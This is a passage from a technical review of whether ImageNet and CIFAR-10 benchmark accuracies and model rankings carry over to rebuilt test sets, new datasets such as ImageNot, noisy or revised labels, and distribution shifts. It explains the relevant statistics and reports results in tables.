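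A curve fits the full range better. Recht and colleagues obtained it by putting each accuracy α through Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On this scale one straight line describes all 67 models. They also give a simple model that would produce such a line. Each image has a difficulty τ, each classifier has a skill *s*, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(*s* − τ). If difficulty follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy is

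$$\alpha = \Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

Moving to another test set changes μ and σ but not the classifiers' skill, so all scores shift and the ranking stays the same. The researchers offer this model only as an illustration. Some classifiers did swap places in the real rankings, so real images are not equally hard for all of them.

### Was test-set reuse to blame?

Let *S* be the old test set, *D* the distribution it came from, and *S′* and *D′* the new set and its distribution. If *A* is a model's accuracy on each, the drop splits into three parts:

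$$A_S - A_{S'} = (A_S - A_D) + (A_D - A_{D'}) + (A_{D'} - A_{S'})$$

The first part is the adaptivity gap, the inflation that comes from choosing models by their scores on *S*. The second is the distribution gap, any systematic difference in difficulty between the old and new images. The third, which Recht and colleagues call the generalization gap, is only sampling error here, because no one had tuned a model on the new images. With 10,000 images, this error stays within two points even at 99.99% confidence, so it can't explain an 11-point drop.

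The other two parts can't be separated for a single model, so Recht and colleagues compared models from different years. Later models came after more rounds of tuning on the same test images. If this reuse caused the drop, their scores should be the most inflated and should fall the furthest. Each point gained on the old set would then bring less than one point on the new one, giving a slope below 1. The slopes were 1.69 for CIFAR-10 (95% interval 1.63 to 1.76) and 1.11 for ImageNet (1.07 to 1.19).

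In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, a set of lecture slides named after the paper he co-wrote, Schmidt concludes, "No overfitting despite 10 years of test set re-use". The paper is rightly more careful and acknowledges that reuse might have inflated every model's score by about the same amount. If all the old scores were 3 points too high, the line would move down by roughly that much and its slope would barely change.

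The slope could also stay above 1 even if reuse inflated scores more over time, because harder images can raise the slope on their own. For example, if harder images alone would have given a slope of 1.3 on ImageNet and growing inflation lowered it to 1.11, the published line would look the same.

The finding that better models lose less also depends on measuring losses in percentage points. For a model at 98% accuracy, a loss of only two points doubles the error rate. In their first study, Recht and colleagues noted that error rates about tripled for some of the stronger CIFAR-10 models but rose by a factor of only 1.7 to 2.3 for simpler ones. When the published accuracies are converted to the normal-curve scale, PNASNet lost 0.36 units on ImageNet and AlexNet lost 0.31, so the better model lost slightly more. On CIFAR-10, the best model lost 0.45 and the weakest 0.50. Neither comparison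 is evidence of overfitting, since a wider spread of difficulty in the new images could have the same effect. But the slopes above 1 are weaker evidence against overfitting than they first appear.

The results on the new images do rule out the worst case, in which researchers had tuned their models to the quirks of 10,000 test pictures without getting better at classifying new ones. The best CIFAR-10 model led ResNet-110 by 4.9 percentage points on the old images and by 10.3 on the new ones. Cutout, a technique that hides part of each training image, raised one network's accuracy by only 0.1 points on the old images but by about 1.5 on the new ones.

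Cross-validation gives better evidence against a uniform inflation of the old scores. Recht and colleagues moved the old ImageNet validation images into the training data, held out 50,000 training images in their place, and trained a ResNet-50 from scratch. They did this five times with different held-out images. If the network's design specifically suited the validation images, it should have done worse on the held-out training images. Its top-5 accuracy was 92.5% on the validation images, 92.6% on each of the five held-out sets after rounding, and 84.7% on the new test set. Three CIFAR-10 models also kept their accuracy on held-out training images. The check is imperfect because researchers also tune their designs to fit the training images, and ImageNet's training images came from more sources than its validation images. Still, the results suggest that the new images are the main cause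 of the drop in accuracy.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 did not show what made the new images harder. The original test set contained about 800 near-duplicates of training images, but these could explain at most one percentage point of the drop. Retuning a VGG network raised its accuracy on the new images only from 85.3% to 85.8%, and adding half of the new images to its training data helped no more than that. A network trained to tell old test images from new ones was right at most 53.1% of the time, barely better than guessing. Nine graduate students labelled the images in each set that were hardest for models, and did about as well on the new ones as on the old. That experiment included only 115 new images, so it could have missed a modest difference.

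### How often people accept an image

On ImageNet, the researchers had a measure of difficulty that did not depend on any model, called selection frequency. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers shown the image who ticked it as showing its class. If nine of ten workers shown a photograph under "throne" tick it, its selection frequency is 0.9. A low selection frequency may mean a wrong label, an obscured object or a class that people misunderstand. For instance, many workers confused the class "nail", meaning the fastener, with fingernails.

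Recht and colleagues built three test sets from the same Flickr candidates. MatchedFrequency, which was used for all the ImageNet results above, matches the distribution of selection frequencies in each class of the old validation set. Threshold0.7 contains images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and TopImages contains the ten images with the highest selection frequency in each class. The average selection frequency in the old validation set was 0.71.

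| New test set | Average selection frequency | Change in top-1 accuracy (points) | Change in top-5 accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 | +1.8 |
| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 | −1.2 |
| MatchedFrequency | 0.73 | −11.8 | −8.2 |

The choice among these three rules changed average top-1 accuracy by 14 points. That is about the gap between the best and weakest networks, excluding AlexNet and two small networks designed to match it. The researchers had checked the photographs in all three sets by hand, and any of the sets could pass for a fair ImageNet test. An accuracy of 80% on ImageNet therefore depends partly on how strictly someone filtered the photographs. The relationship between old and new scores was linear on all three sets, so any of them would have been enough to rank the models.

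The MatchedFrequency images had a slightly higher average selection frequency than the original images, 0.73 against 0.71, so they should have been no harder. Yet models' accuracy was almost 12 points lower on them.

### Noise in the matching

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that the original and rebuilt test sets differed in how often people in general would accept their images. The estimates of these frequencies had matched, but they were rough because each came from only ten workers.

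Their analogy uses two piles of coins. Coins in the first pile always land heads, and those in the second are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that land heads every time, about one in a thousand. These have the same recorded flips as the rigged coins, but when someone flips the kept coins again, about half will land tails.

Flickr search results contain many poor matches for the search term, while ImageNet's makers had already filtered theirs. Suppose a Flickr photograph and an ImageNet photograph are each judged to match their label by seven workers out of ten. Because poor matches are more common in the Flickr pool, the Flickr photograph's score is more likely to be too high, and the ImageNet photograph's score is more likely to be too low. Pairing them therefore puts a harder image in the new test set. The noise in each image's score is unbiased, but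 choosing images by their noisy scores creates a bias.

Engstrom and colleagues work this out for a simplified case in which the true frequencies follow beta distributions, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. With *n* workers per image, and α and β setting the shape of the Flickr curve, the new set is a mixture:

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{ImageNet}} + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{Flickr}}$$

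Here each *p* is the distribution of true frequencies in its source. If α and β are both 2, matching with ten workers produces a set whose distribution is a mixture of 71% ImageNet's and 29% unfiltered Flickr's. Forty workers would raise the ImageNet share to 91%, but no finite number would raise it to 100%.

To measure the real effect, Engstrom and colleagues showed all the new images and a subset of the old ones to 40 fresh workers each. The old images averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%. Both figures are higher than in the first study, probably because the team admitted only workers with good records. More importantly, the new images went from 2 points above the old ones to 4.5 points below.

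The bias also appears in the original data. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers' answers per image instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise is the cause. When they matched images on five workers' answers and measured the chosen images on other workers' answers, the average frequency fell from 0.71 to 0.69.

They then estimated how models would have scored if the match had worked. They took each model's accuracy on new images at each level of selection frequency and weighted the levels by how common they are among the old images. Using the uncorrected 40-worker frequencies cut the average gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. Those frequencies are still a little noisy, so a weaker form of the same bias remains. A standard correction, which leaves out one worker at a time to see how the estimate depends on the number of workers,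 brought the gap to 4.6. Modelling the true frequencies directly brought it to 3.6, with a margin of 1.5 points. By this last estimate, about 8 of the original 11.7 points came from photographs that people also found less convincing.

This weakens the comparison with five years of progress, because most of the lost accuracy is not evidence that models fail on photographs as clear as the old ones. Recht and colleagues had already suspected small differences in the human labelling, so the two teams agree on where to look for the cause but differ on how alarming the drop is.

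Engstrom and colleagues cannot say how much of the remaining 3.6 points comes from reuse and how much from other differences between the images. Some of it may be more bias of the same kind, because their model does not account for some workers ticking more boxes than others. The old images had also passed two rounds of human judgement several years apart, while the new ones had passed only one, which would favour the old images if people's criteria changed in between.

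*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption* gives another reason for the drop.

*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) reports that more of the new photographs show objects from several classes. A model that correctly names an object other than the labeled one is marked wrong, and the paper attributes a substantial part of the drop to this. This explanation may overlap with Engstrom and colleagues', so the two shares can't simply be added. Some labels in the new set also seem to be wrong despite the 33 rounds of checking. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports results for 36 models on the new images that at least 50 of 66 other classifiers had got wrong. The models averaged 72% on the whole set and 23% on these images, but 45% on those among them with verified labels.

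None of this changes the ranking much. After Engstrom and colleagues' correction, old and new accuracies still follow a straight line, so a model that was well ahead on the old images is also well ahead on the new ones. The slope falls from 1.13 in their uncorrected data to 1.01, with a margin of error of 0.09. A one-point lead on the old test set therefore corresponds to a lead of about one point on the new images, rather than more, and the slope is no longer evidence against overfitting that grows with time. The corrected scores also have wider margins of error, so they are no better at separating the top few models. Both test sets contain Flickr photographs of the same 1,000 classes, and people had filtered the photographs for being recognisable.

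## ImageNot and noisy labels: whether rankings survive a different dataset

The rebuilt ImageNet test set used the same classes as the original and photographs from the same website. A harder test of a ranking is a dataset with different classes, where every network needs new training. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) tested 16 networks with ImageNet accuracies between 71.6% and 80.8% on 12 other datasets. These had between 2,040 and 75,750 training images and covered subjects including food, cars, aircraft, flowers, textures and scenes.

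### Sixteen networks on twelve datasets

Kornblith and colleagues used each network in three ways. First, they froze the network after its ImageNet training and trained only a simple classifier on its "features", the second-to-last layer's output for each image. Second, they fine-tuned the network, continuing to train all of it on the new images. Third, they trained the same architecture, or network design, from scratch, without using anything learned from ImageNet.

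To average results over easy and hard datasets, they converted each accuracy *p* to log odds:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

On this scale, a rise from 50% to 60% counts as much as a rise from 98% to about 98.7%. The table shows how well ImageNet accuracy predicted average accuracy on the 12 datasets. Like the rank correlations, Pearson's *r* runs from −1 to 1, but it measures how closely the points follow a straight line.

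| Use of the network | Pearson's *r* | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed features | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Trained from scratch | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Fixed features, developers' published networks | 0.37 | 0.48 |

The weaker result for training from scratch comes mostly from the smaller datasets. The correlation was 0.86 on the five datasets with more than 10,000 training images, but on the seven smaller ones it was 0.29, which could be chance. A better design probably shows its advantage only when there are enough training images.

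The last row shows a risk of downloading a network and using its features as they are. For the first three rows, Kornblith and colleagues trained all 16 networks on ImageNet with the same settings. When they used the original developers' published versions instead, the correlation was no longer statistically significant. They traced the problem to four training choices, including dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. In their tests on Inception networks, these choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a point, but their effect on the other datasets was about as large as the difference between the best and worst of the 16 networks. Fine-tuning removed most of this effect.

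Training on ImageNet sometimes added little. The Inception v4 network reached 93.3% accuracy on a dataset of car models when it was trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned, and 92.7% when it was trained from scratch. ImageNet has more car photographs than the car dataset (12,455 against 8,144), but it sorts them into 10 broad types rather than 196 classes. Inception v4 was still the most accurate of the networks on cars, so its design worked well there too, even though ImageNet training barely improved its accuracy.

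### Building a dataset unlike ImageNet

In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) argue that most earlier studies could not isolate the quality of a network's design. Some of those studies altered ImageNet's images. Others took new photographs from Flickr, kept the ImageNet classes, or copied its human annotation procedure. Most also tested networks already trained on ImageNet. Any of these links to ImageNet might keep a ranking stable. If network A learned ImageNet's dog breeds better than network B, A will probably also do better on new photographs of those breeds, but that is little help in choosing a design for a different problem.

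Salaudeen and Hardt therefore built a dataset that matched ImageNet's size, with 1,000 classes of 1,000 training images each, but otherwise had as little in common with it as they could manage. The images came from LAION-5B, a collection of 5.8 billion captioned pictures from web pages. They listed the WordNet nouns that occurred in the captions, then removed those that belonged to an ImageNet class or had too few pictures. Of the remaining nouns, they kept only those that had no narrower term below them and that a filter had not marked as unsafe.

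They matched pictures to classes using RoBERTa, a language model that turns texts into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. They compared each picture's caption with the dictionary definition of the class noun and dropped classes whose best-matching captions had an average similarity below 0.82. No person checked any of the labels.

RoBERTa works only on text and was not trained on ImageNet. ImageNot still has a weak link to ImageNet through CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. Salaudeen and Hardt say that CLIP's training involved knowledge of ImageNet. LAION's creators used CLIP to discard poorly matching captions, and Salaudeen and Hardt used it again to choose the final 1,000 classes.

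ImageNot has classes such as "cleats" and "batter", while ImageNet has classes such as "Irish terrier" and "Blenheim spaniel". A network trained to tell pictures from the two datasets apart was right 97% of the time, compared with at most 53.1% for telling old CIFAR-10 test images from new ones. Some of the 97% must be due to the pictures having different subjects, since ImageNot and ImageNet share no classes.

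### Why ImageNet's photographs look alike

ImageNot's procedure came from an earlier project that kept ImageNet's classes and changed only how images were selected. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2023) searched a 400-million-image version of LAION for images whose captions contained the name of an ImageNet class and resembled its definition. The resulting dataset, LAIONet, has 822,000 images in 915 of the 1,000 classes. Networks trained on ImageNet scored 5 to 12 points lower on LAIONet than on ImageNet. Accuracy fell by another 5 to 10 points when they weighted each class by how common it was in LAIONet.

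LAIONet's pictures did not seem harder to recognise than ImageNet's. The accuracy of CLIP, which learns from captions, differed by only about 2% between the two datasets, though Shirali and Hardt acknowledge that CLIP may have an advantage on LAIONet. But in almost two thirds of the classes, LAIONet's pictures were significantly less similar to each other than ImageNet's, and the networks did poorly in the classes where LAIONet was more varied.

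Shirali and Hardt explain this by who or what chose the pictures. Let *X* be a picture, *T* its caption, and *S* = 1 mean that it entered the dataset. LAIONet's selection depended only on the caption, so

$$p(X \mid T, S=1) = p(X \mid T)$$

ImageNot selected pictures using only their captions, so among pictures with the same caption, selection did not depend on how they looked. A caption such as "our dog at the beach" fits both a close portrait and a photo where the dog is a distant speck, and either could be included. ImageNet's workers, by contrast, saw the pictures and could prefer the portrait.

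Three comparisons support this explanation. Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set in several versions, and the versions whose pictures fewer workers had accepted were closer to LAIONet. Other researchers had recovered the captions of about a third of ImageNet's photographs. Some of these captions fitted many other classes better than the photograph's own class, so those photographs were probably not selected for their text alone. When Shirali and Hardt searched LAION for the captions most similar to the recovered ones, the pictures they found varied more than ImageNet's.

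An ImageNet score is therefore partly a score on typical-looking examples. Somebody whose camera takes whatever passes in front of it should expect less.

### Nine architectures in the same order

Salaudeen and Hardt chose nine architectures that had marked a change in network design. Among the published networks, EfficientNet V2-L has the highest ImageNet accuracy, followed by ConvNeXt Large and then Vision Transformer B/16. ResNet-152 is fourth, ahead of Inception V3 in fifth place and DenseNet-161 in sixth. MobileNet V3 Large is seventh, VGG-19 eighth and AlexNet last. Salaudeen and Hardt then trained each architecture from scratch on ImageNot and tested it on held-out ImageNot images. The ranking was the same.

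Researchers who know the expected ranking can produce it by accident if they keep adjusting a network until it ranks where they expect. To prevent this, Salaudeen and Hardt fixed the number of tuning runs per network in advance and tuned the same few settings for every network. They widened the search only if a network failed to train, and then they widened it for all the networks.

ImageNot describes the tuning and training budgets as equal, but its settings give the networks very different training lengths. AlexNet, VGG-19, Inception, DenseNet and ResNet had 90 passes through the data, the Vision Transformer had 300, and ConvNeXt, EfficientNet and MobileNet had 600, although training could stop early. The top three networks also used newer techniques, such as blending training images together. So the experiment compares designs together with their training recipes. Training length alone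 can't explain the order, because MobileNet came seventh with 600 passes.

Accuracy ranged from 57% to 85% on ImageNet and from about 40% to about 60% on ImageNot. When Salaudeen and Hardt divided each network's accuracy by AlexNet's, the results for the two datasets fell close to a line with a slope of 1.01, with a correlation of 0.99. The best network was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both. But from AlexNet to EfficientNet, the error rate fell by about 65% on ImageNet (from 43% to 15%) and by only about a third on ImageNot (from about 60% to about 40%).

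### Rankings as the main product of a benchmark

In an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt generalises from results like these and calls model rankings the "primary scientific export" of machine learning benchmarks. He argues that rankings carry over surprisingly well from one dataset to another, although accuracies do not, even when the datasets are similar. On this view, the 11-point drop on the rebuilt ImageNet test set was not a failure of the benchmark, because nobody should have expected accuracy to stay the same.

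Nine networks ranked in the same order on ImageNet and ImageNot. Since nine networks can be ordered in 362,880 ways, this is strong evidence that the match isn't chance, but weaker evidence that a benchmark can separate networks with similar accuracy. The nine span 28 points on ImageNet, an average of 3.5 points between neighbours, while a new paper may claim an advance of half a point. Salaudeen and Hardt included some close pairs, such as EfficientNet and ConvNeXt. But when they trained networks on CIFAR-10 from three random starts each, the error bars overlapped for most of the best ones.

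The choice of networks may also have helped the rankings survive. Salaudeen and Hardt judged an architecture's influence by whether the main software libraries offered it. Architectures become popular partly because they work on users' own images, so one that did well on ImageNet and badly elsewhere was less likely to be among the nine.

ImageNot also resembles ImageNet in that both consist of web images sorted under WordNet nouns, and they are the same size. The size matters because, as Salaudeen and Hardt acknowledge, rankings of models trained from scratch agreed poorly with ImageNet rankings on the smaller datasets used by Kornblith and colleagues. Because its images come from the web, ImageNot doesn't test whether rankings hold on datasets gathered elsewhere.

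Salaudeen and Hardt suggest that ImageNot could have driven the same advances if researchers had used it instead of ImageNet. Their experiment supports part of this, since a laboratory that had invented ResNet would have seen it beat VGG on ImageNot. The experiment did not test whether researchers would have reached ResNet through hundreds of small improvements measured on noisier data.

Hardt limits the claim to the ImageNet era. Today's large models learn from web data, and one may outrank another because its training data included more material like the test. He suggests fine-tuning all of them on the same task-specific data before comparing them.

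Freiesleben and Zezulka assess each inference from an ImageNet score separately and reach a similar verdict. They consider the inference to new images of the same kind well supported, with some remaining concern about test-set reuse. They reject the inference to absolute error rates on other datasets, because those rates change too much from one source of images to another. They find the inference to image classification in general plausible within limits, though weakened by the single label per image and the top-5 rule. They consider the inference to model rankings on other datasets much better supported, and sufficient for tracking engineering progress. However, they are too generous in summarizing Kornblith and colleagues' result as near-perfect rank preservation, which fits the fine-tuned networks and the fixed features but not the networks trained from scratch.

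### Why random label errors keep the order

ImageNot's labels contain many more errors than ImageNet's, and its ranking was the same. Simple algebra shows why this is possible. Suppose there are two classes, a share *q* of the test labels is correct, and the errors strike at random. A model with true accuracy *a* gets credit when it and the label are both right, and also when both are wrong. Its measured accuracy is

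$$qa + (1-q)(1-a) = (1-q) + (2q-1)\,a$$

With 10% of the labels flipped, a model with a true accuracy of 80% scores 74%, and one with 75% scores 70%. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 4 because it is multiplied by 2*q* − 1 = 0.8, where *q* is the fraction of correct labels. This factor is positive as long as more than half of the labels are correct, so the better model still scores higher on average.

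The smaller gap takes more images to detect. If the two models make their mistakes independently, the expected lead equals the 95% margin of error at about 530 images with clean labels and about 840 with the noisy ones. The number of images needed grows roughly with 1/(2*q* − 1)², where *q* is the fraction of labels that are correct, so with 40% of the labels flipped, detecting the gap would take about 25 times as many images as with clean labels.

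With many classes, a wrong model and a wrong label rarely coincide. If a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other *K* − 1 classes, the measured accuracy is

$$qa + \frac{(1-q)(1-a)}{K-1}$$

For 1,000 classes the second term is almost zero, so every score is multiplied by about *q*. With 10% of the labels wrong, the 80% and 75% models would score 72.0% and 67.5%. The ratio between any two models' scores also stays the same. Random errors in 30% of the labels would turn ImageNet's range of 57% to 85% into about 40% to 60%, which is close to what Salaudeen and Hardt measured on ImageNot. This doesn't prove that 30% of ImageNot's labels are wrong, because its classes are different, its pictures are more varied, and the networks also learned from noisy labels. But it shows that scores can fall this much without the ranking changing.

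### One label per image

Benchmark makers usually collect several labels for each test image and take a majority vote. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) asks whether this is a good use of money when the aim is to find the better of two models. The paper assumes two classes, a fixed budget of labels, and annotators who are right more often than not. The budget can buy one label each for many images, or *m* labels each for 1/*m* as many images.

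Their answer is one label per image. A vote among three annotators is correct with probability 3*q*² − 2*q*³, so at *q* = 0.9 it raises label accuracy to 97.2%. The measured gap between the models then grows by a factor of

$$1 + 2q(1-q)$$

Taking the majority vote of three labels per image widens the measured gap between two models by a factor of 1.18 at *q* = 0.9, and by at most 1.5. Using the same number of labels on three times as many images shrinks the sampling error by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, which is always a larger improvement. Suppose the models with accuracies of 80% and 75% make independent mistakes and 900 labels are available. By the usual normal approximation, 900 images with one label each identify the better model about 98% of the time, compared with about 92% for 300 images with three labels each.

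This comparison is only suggestive for small test sets, so Dorner and Hardt's proof uses Cramér's theorem, which gives the rate at which a rare event becomes rarer as the sample grows. Suppose an image favours the better model with probability *x*, the worse one with probability *y*, and neither with probability *z*. The chance that *n* images fail to put the better model ahead then falls roughly as

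$$\left(z + 2\sqrt{xy}\right)^n$$

In the example, every three labels reduce this chance by about 0.7% if each goes to a different image, and by about 0.3% if all three go to the same image. The proof covers sufficiently large budgets. For small budgets, Dorner and Hardt checked more than four billion combinations of settings by computer, and collecting one label per image was always better.

The advice goes against common practice, including ImageNet's, and against a suggestion by Recht and colleagues to pay for expert labels on test sets. Dorner and Hardt acknowledge that several labels per image may be worthwhile if someone needs a model's exact accuracy, or if images are expensive to obtain, as they can be in medicine. They also recommend collecting several labels per image for a small first sample, to find out where annotators misunderstand the task. The theorem covers only two classes,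 and with more, the result may depend on how the votes are combined.

### When label errors favour one model

The algebra so far assumes that wrong labels do not favour either model. Only images on which the models disagree affect their order. Let *B* be the share of images that only the better model gets right and *W* the share that only the worse one gets right, and let *q*_B and *q*_W be the label accuracy on those two groups. Dorner and Hardt show that the expected measured lead is

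$$(2q_B - 1)\,B - (2q_W - 1)\,W$$

If *B* is 10% and *W* is 5%, the better model truly leads by 5 points. Suppose that 90% of the labels are correct on the images where the worse model wins, but only 60% on the images where the better model wins. The measured lead is then 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2 points, so the worse model ranks higher. With the other values fixed, the order flips when *q*_B falls below 70%. A larger test set would only make the wrong ranking more certain.

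More labels per image can help in this case, since a majority vote brings both groups closer to full accuracy. But voting works only if most annotators get the image right. Volkov and colleagues, who relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, describe a snake labelled "Saharan horned viper" that was actually a sidewinder, a species that looks nearly identical to non-experts. They identified it by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Ten untrained workers would probably all have made the same mistake.

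A model can also learn such mistakes. ImageNet's training and test labels came from the same kind of process, so a network that has learned the annotators' habits is marked correct for repeating them. All nine of Salaudeen and Hardt's architectures could learn these habits on both datasets, which may be one reason their order was so stable. A model trained on web captions has had less exposure to ImageNet's peculiarities.

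### What new labels do to the ranking

ImageNet's creators checked 80 categories of the larger database and estimated that 99.7% of the images were labeled correctly. In the validation set, 12% of the labels were wrong. Volkov and colleagues found that a third of the validation images show objects from more than one ImageNet class, and that 3.8% show no object from any class.

These shares depend on the instructions given to annotators. When Lucas Beyer and colleagues relabelled the validation set in 2020, 14.9% of the images received several labels. Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher share to initially asking annotators to label every visible object. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, Beyer and colleagues found that the gains from one model to the next became smaller once several labels could count as correct. By 2021, Curtis Northcutt and colleagues had estimated label error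 rates for ImageNet and other popular benchmarks. They argued that such errors make benchmarks unstable.

The table shows how the new labels affected the results of the ten models that Volkov and colleagues tested. It excludes images with no valid class. Supervised models learn from ImageNet's training labels. Caption models learn to match web images with their accompanying text. Multimodal language models are general-purpose systems that accept images and answer in words.

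| Model | Type | Old labels | New labels | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Supervised | 91.3% | 91.4% | 1 | 1 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | Supervised | 89.8% | 90.5% | 2 | 2 |
| EfficientNetV2 | Supervised | 87.1% | 88.2% | 3 | 5 |
| SigLIP 2 giant | Caption | 86.7% | 89.0% | 4 | 3 |
| DINOv3 | Supervised | 86.5% | 87.7% | 5 | 7 |
| SigLIP 2 | Caption | 85.8% | 88.4% | 6 | 4 |
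| SigLIP | Caption | 84.9% | 87.9% | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal | 72.5% | 77.6% | 8 | 8 |
| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal | 71.0% | 77.0% | 9 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 | Multimodal | 69.5% | 74.9% | 10 | 10 |

Spearman's coefficient for the two rankings is 0.92 across all the models, but only 0.3 for the five in the middle, which were within about two points of each other on the old labels. Both columns use the same images, so chance differences between image samples can't explain the changes in rank. They come from the new labels and from a looser scoring rule that accepts any valid label.

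Four of the 45 pairs of models changed order, and in each, a supervised model fell behind a caption model. The order within each type did not change. The old labels ranked similar models well but favored supervised models over the others, by enough to change the order only where scores were close. GPT-5.4, for example, narrowed its gap with EVA-02 by 5 points but still trailed by almost 14.

*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by much of the same team, helps show where the advantage comes from. The team relabelled 625 of the classes and tested 13 models. On 16,177 single-class images whose original labels were correct, EVA-02 came first with 96.4%, and the multimodal model InternVL3.5 came eleventh with 71.1%. On 1,894 single-class images whose original labels were wrong, InternVL3.5 came first with 39.0%, and EVA-02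 came twelfth with 26.8%. EVA-02's low score on the second group is consistent with the idea that supervised models had learned some of the labelling mistakes.

The new labels may also be biased, because annotators in both studies could see classes suggested by a model. In the later study, the suggestions came from OpenCLIP, a caption model, so they may have steered annotators towards the answers that other caption models give. The new labels also contained errors. Kisel and colleagues asked annotators to recheck the images whose old and new labels disagreed, and included predictions from GPT-4o, another multimodal model, among the anonymous suggestions. The annotators accepted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own in about half of the cases. GPT-4o's measured accuracy on the single-class images in this group rose from 34% to 55%.

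Multimodal models are also difficult to score because they answer in free text, which researchers must convert into one of the 1,000 classes. On a sample of 625 images with the old labels, GPT-4o scored 99.6% when it chose between the recorded label and three random alternatives, and 74.7% when it chose from the full list of classes. The answer format also changed the models' ranking. Kisel and colleagues tested four multimodal models on all 31,250 images. InternVL3.5 came second when the models had to pick a name from the full list and any other answer counted as wrong. It came last when the models could describe the image freely and the researchers matched each description to the nearest class.

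## Models tested on shifted images without retraining

Salaudeen and Hardt retrained every network on ImageNot's images. People who install a finished classifier often can't retrain it, because nobody has labelled pictures from the new camera, hospital or year. This creates a distribution shift, a systematic difference between the images the classifier was trained on and those it must classify later. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models to test whether scores on the original test set still predict accuracy after such a shift.

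### Three thousand models, mostly on a line

Miller and colleagues trained many models on images from one source, then measured each model's accuracy on held-out images from that source and on images from another source. They plotted the two accuracies against each other. The models ranged from nearest neighbours and random forests to convolutional networks and vision transformers.

Some of the shifts were mild, such as the rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. Others came from WILDS, a collection of datasets modelled on practical uses. In its satellite task, a model sorts images into 62 kinds of land or building use. The training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the shifted ones from 2016 to 2018. The shifted score is the model's accuracy in the region where it does worst, usually Africa. In the wildlife task, the training photographs come from 243 automatic cameras and the shifted ones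 from 48 others.

The table shows how closely the models' scores fit a straight line. *R²* is the share of the variation in shifted scores that the line accounts for.

| Training images | Shifted test images | *R²* |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | Rebuilt ImageNet test set | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 (same classes, pictures from ImageNet) | 0.991 |
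| CIFAR-10 | Test images with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, after pretraining on ImageNet | New cameras | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs only | New cameras | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test images with random (Gaussian) noise | 0.44 |
| Tissue samples from three hospitals | A new hospital | 0.40 |

On CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, changing a model's settings, training time or number of training images moved it along the same line. The wildlife result for models without pretraining is weak for a linear trend, though the study counts it as one. Part of the scatter is measurement error, because the wildlife score averages over species and some species have ten or fewer test photographs.

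A high *R²* does not guarantee a reliable ranking. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of methods for predicting accuracy on shifted images, reports a case with a high *R²* and a low Spearman coefficient, because a few very low accuracies dominated the fit. It therefore uses Spearman's coefficient as its main measure. Miller and colleagues conjecture that, for shifts such as the one to the rebuilt ImageNet test set, the line predicts accuracy to within one percentage point. That is accurate enough to distinguish ResNet from AlexNet, but leading models often differ by less than a point.

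### The probit scale

These lines are straight only after a change of scale. Miller and colleagues converted each accuracy with Φ⁻¹, as Recht and colleagues had done for the rebuilt ImageNet test set. Statisticians call this the probit scale. The line is then

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) = \text{slope} \times \Phi^{-1}(\text{original accuracy}) + \text{offset}$$

Suppose the slope is 1 and the offset is −0.8.

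| Original accuracy | On the probit scale | After subtracting 0.8 | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | −0.80 | 21% |
| 60% | 0.25 | −0.55 | 29% |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.48 | 68% |
| 95% | 1.64 | 0.84 | 80% |

A model that improves from 90% to 95% on the benchmark gains about 12 points on the shifted images, while one that improves from 50% to 60% gains only 8. A small gain near the top of a benchmark can therefore go with a larger gain on other images. However, the improvement from 90% to 95% halves the error rate on the benchmark but reduces it by only a little over a third on the shifted images.

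The steepness also magnifies measurement error. Near 95%, an error of half a point in the original score changes the predicted shifted accuracy by about 1.4 points. The benchmark alone doesn't give the line's slope and offset, so predicting a model's accuracy on new images requires labeling some of them and testing a few other models on them first. Ranking the models requires only that the line exists and slopes upwards.

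### Accuracy above the line

Researchers have proposed many ways to make classifiers robust, meaning that they lose less accuracy under a shift. A method can raise shifted accuracy simply by producing a better model, which moves it up the line. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate the two effects. Let β(*x*) be the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for an ordinary model with original accuracy *x*. Then

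$$\text{effective robustness} = \text{shifted accuracy} - \beta(\text{original accuracy})$$

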